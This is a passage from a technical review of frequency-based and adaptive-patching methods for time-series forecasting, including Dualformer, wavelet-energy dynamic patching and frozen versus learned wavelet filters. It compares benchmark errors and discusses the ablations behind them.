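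Real networks lose less than this. Most Transformers add each layer's input back to its output, so in the example the alternation falls to 60% of its size relative to the level, instead of 20%. In a patch-based model, the averaging weakens only differences between patches, so it does not weaken a fast wave that looks the same in every patch.

Dualformer's remedy is to give each layer its own frequency band, with the fastest first. If a window has M frequency coefficients and the model has N layers, layer n receives the indices from $p_n$ to $p_n+\alpha M$, where

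$$p_n=M(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

With L = 96, three layers and α = 0.4, the first layer works on cycles of about 2 to 3 steps, the second on cycles of about 3 to 7 steps, and the third on all cycles longer than about 5 steps. The bands overlap, so no frequency is lost. Researchers tune α, and the formula then fixes the bands, so training only determines how the model uses each band.

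Each layer processes its band with both ordinary attention and a method that looks for delays at which the series repeats. The weight of the second method is the share of the window's energy in its strongest frequency and the next two harmonics. This measure can understate periodicity. The three-hour rush described earlier would score just under 70% even if it repeated perfectly, because the rest of its energy lies in higher harmonics. Dualformer was relatively weak on Traffic, which Bai and Kawahara attribute to competitors that explicitly extract the dominant periods.

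Dualformer had the lowest or joint lowest average MSE on six of eight datasets, but never by more than about 2%. That lead means little because the comparison seems to mix window lengths. The Dualformer paper states a window of 96 steps and reports an error of 0.221 for PatchTST on Weather, but *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* reran PatchTST with that window and got 0.259.

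The most relevant ablation compares the layered bands with four alternatives, in which every layer gets the full spectrum, only low frequencies, only high frequencies or a random band. The layered version did best on both datasets, Traffic and Weather, but on Traffic it only slightly beat the full-spectrum and low-frequency versions. Traffic has predictable fast harmonics, so if attention were destroying valuable detail, the full-spectrum version should have done clearly worse there.

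Another ablation is hard to interpret because the reduced model probably failed to train. Removing the branch that detects repeating delays raised the error on ETTh1 from 0.407 to 1.045, about the error expected from forecasting the training mean. The remaining branch uses ordinary attention, as does PatchTST, which has an error of 0.418 in the same table.

### Patches of varying length

A fixed patch length applies the same resolution to every part of a window. Adaptive methods use shorter patches where the series seems to need them. *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* decides this from the frequency content of each part:

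1. A low-pass and a high-pass filter split the window into a slow and a fast part, and each part keeps every second value. Repeating this on the slow part gives several bands, from fine to coarse. This is a discrete wavelet transform.
2. The method stretches each band back to the length of the window and divides the window into short segments of 2 to 16 steps.
3. It labels each segment with the detail band that has the most energy there.
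4. It merges neighbouring segments with the same label into one patch.

The method makes patches short where the dominant frequency band keeps changing. A steady fast oscillation would form one long patch because its dominant band stays the same, although the method is often described as cutting finer where a series changes quickly. Patches averaged 24 steps on ETTh1 and 6 on Traffic.

Each patch token holds little more than the maximum, mean and minimum of its values, plus the label. Unlike PatchTST's projection, this discards the order of values within a patch. To compensate, the model adds one token per band, computed from the whole window. This token determines how much attention each patch receives.

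Merging used 48% to 63% fewer tokens than uniform patches of the same base length, with about the same accuracy. *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* also reports larger gains over a "tuned" uniform grid, such as an error of 0.354 against 0.397 on Exchange. But uniform patches at the method's own base length scored 0.357 there, so the tuned grid was a weak baseline. The exact position of the cuts made little difference on seven of the nine datasets, where placing the same number of cuts at random changed the error by about 1% or less. Random placement did more harm on Exchange and the influenza data.

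Other adaptive methods do no better. *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks For Time-Series Forecasting* compared three of them with versions that used a single tuned patch length. In 79% of the comparisons, the two versions' errors differed by at most 2%. The uniform versions were usually faster, and HDMixer's trained 5.7 times as fast on average.

The same paper explains why knowing where detail matters is not enough. With a fixed number of patches, finer patches in one place mean coarser ones elsewhere. Suppose the error in each half of a window is inversely proportional to its resolution, and errors in one half matter three times as much as in the other. The best allocation lowers the total loss by only 7% compared with equal resolution. Allocating resolution in proportion to importance, so that the more important half gets three times as much, does not lower the loss.

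### Frozen and learned wavelets

The wavelet study also provides the cleanest comparison of fixed and learned filters. It trained the same model with the wavelet filters frozen at their standard values and with the filters trainable:

| Dataset | Frozen filter | Learned filter | Change in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.197 | 0.186 | −5.6% |
| Weather | 0.255 | 0.245 | −3.9% |
| ETTm1 | 0.379 | 0.374 | −1.3% |
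| ETTm2 | 0.283 | 0.280 | −1.1% |
| ETTh1 | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.0% |
| ETTh2 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.0% |
| Influenza (weekly) | 1.996 | 1.999 | +0.2% |
| Exchange | 0.366 | 0.369 | +0.8% |
| Traffic | 0.488 | 0.501 | +2.7% |

The changes on ETTm2, Exchange and the influenza data are within the variation between training runs. Learning therefore helped on three other datasets and hurt on Traffic.

No property of the learned filters predicted which datasets' forecasts would improve. Training shifted only 1.6% of the energy between bands on Electricity, where forecasts improved most, and 9% on ETTh2, where they did not improve. The high-pass filter changed more than the low-pass filter on the three datasets sampled every 10 or 15 minutes, but also on Traffic. A penalty that kept the filters close to a true wavelet did not affect the error.

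The filter from Dayag and colleagues also did poorly on Traffic, raising PatchTST's error by 3.1% with L = 96. They blame sensors whose behaviour changed between the training and test periods. At T = 720, removing a single sensor lowered the filtered model's error from 0.528 to 0.361 and PatchTST's from 0.514 to 0.401. These averages imply an MSE for that sensor of about 144 in the filtered model and about 98 in PatchTST. Fitting a filter to the training spectrum may make the model more sensitive to such a change. The same sensor could explain the wavelet result, since that model learns a separate pair of filters for each channel. Rerunning the wavelet model without the sensor would test this.

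### Adaptation against protection from noise

The frozen filters in the wavelet study split the series into bands and keep all of them, unlike low-pass filters, which remove the high frequencies. The comparison therefore shows the value of adjusting a decomposition, not of restoring deleted frequencies. A fixed cutoff like the one in FITS protects against noise by removing the high-frequency components and the weights that later layers would have fitted to them. A learned filter usually leaves both in place. Its few parameters add little variance, but the rest of the model can still overfit the noise that the filter passes.

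Some results fit the idea that fixed structure helps most when data are scarce. With uniform patches, adding the frozen wavelet decomposition lowered the error by 10.5% on the influenza data and 4.8% on Exchange, the two shortest series, but by no more than 1.4% on the other seven datasets. Starting the trainable filters from random or other non-wavelet values raised the error on the influenza data by 42% to 56%, but made almost no difference on Weather. The model evidently cannot learn a good filter from a short series, although starting from wavelet values largely removes the disadvantage. Scarce data are a weaker explanation for why learning the filter hurt accuracy on Traffic. Traffic has only a third as many training rows as Weather, but ETTh1 and ETTh2 have even fewer, and learning the filter did not hurt accuracy on them.

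Comparing results across datasets cannot show how the amount of training data affects the choice between a fixed and a learned filter, for the same reasons as in the downsampling experiments on Weather and Traffic. None of these studies runs the direct test, which is to train both kinds of filter on several amounts of data from one series. You and colleagues recommend a fixed low-pass filter for scarce data, but they base this on a comparison with unfiltered training targets, not with a learned filter. *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* comes closest to the direct test. It cut ETTm1 from 34,560 training rows to 2,160, and the learned version's error at T = 96 rose from 0.313 to 0.826. Repeating those runs with the filter frozen would show whether the small advantage of learning on the full dataset disappears or reverses with less data. A third set of runs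 with a low-pass cutoff would test whether the cutoff protects against noise.
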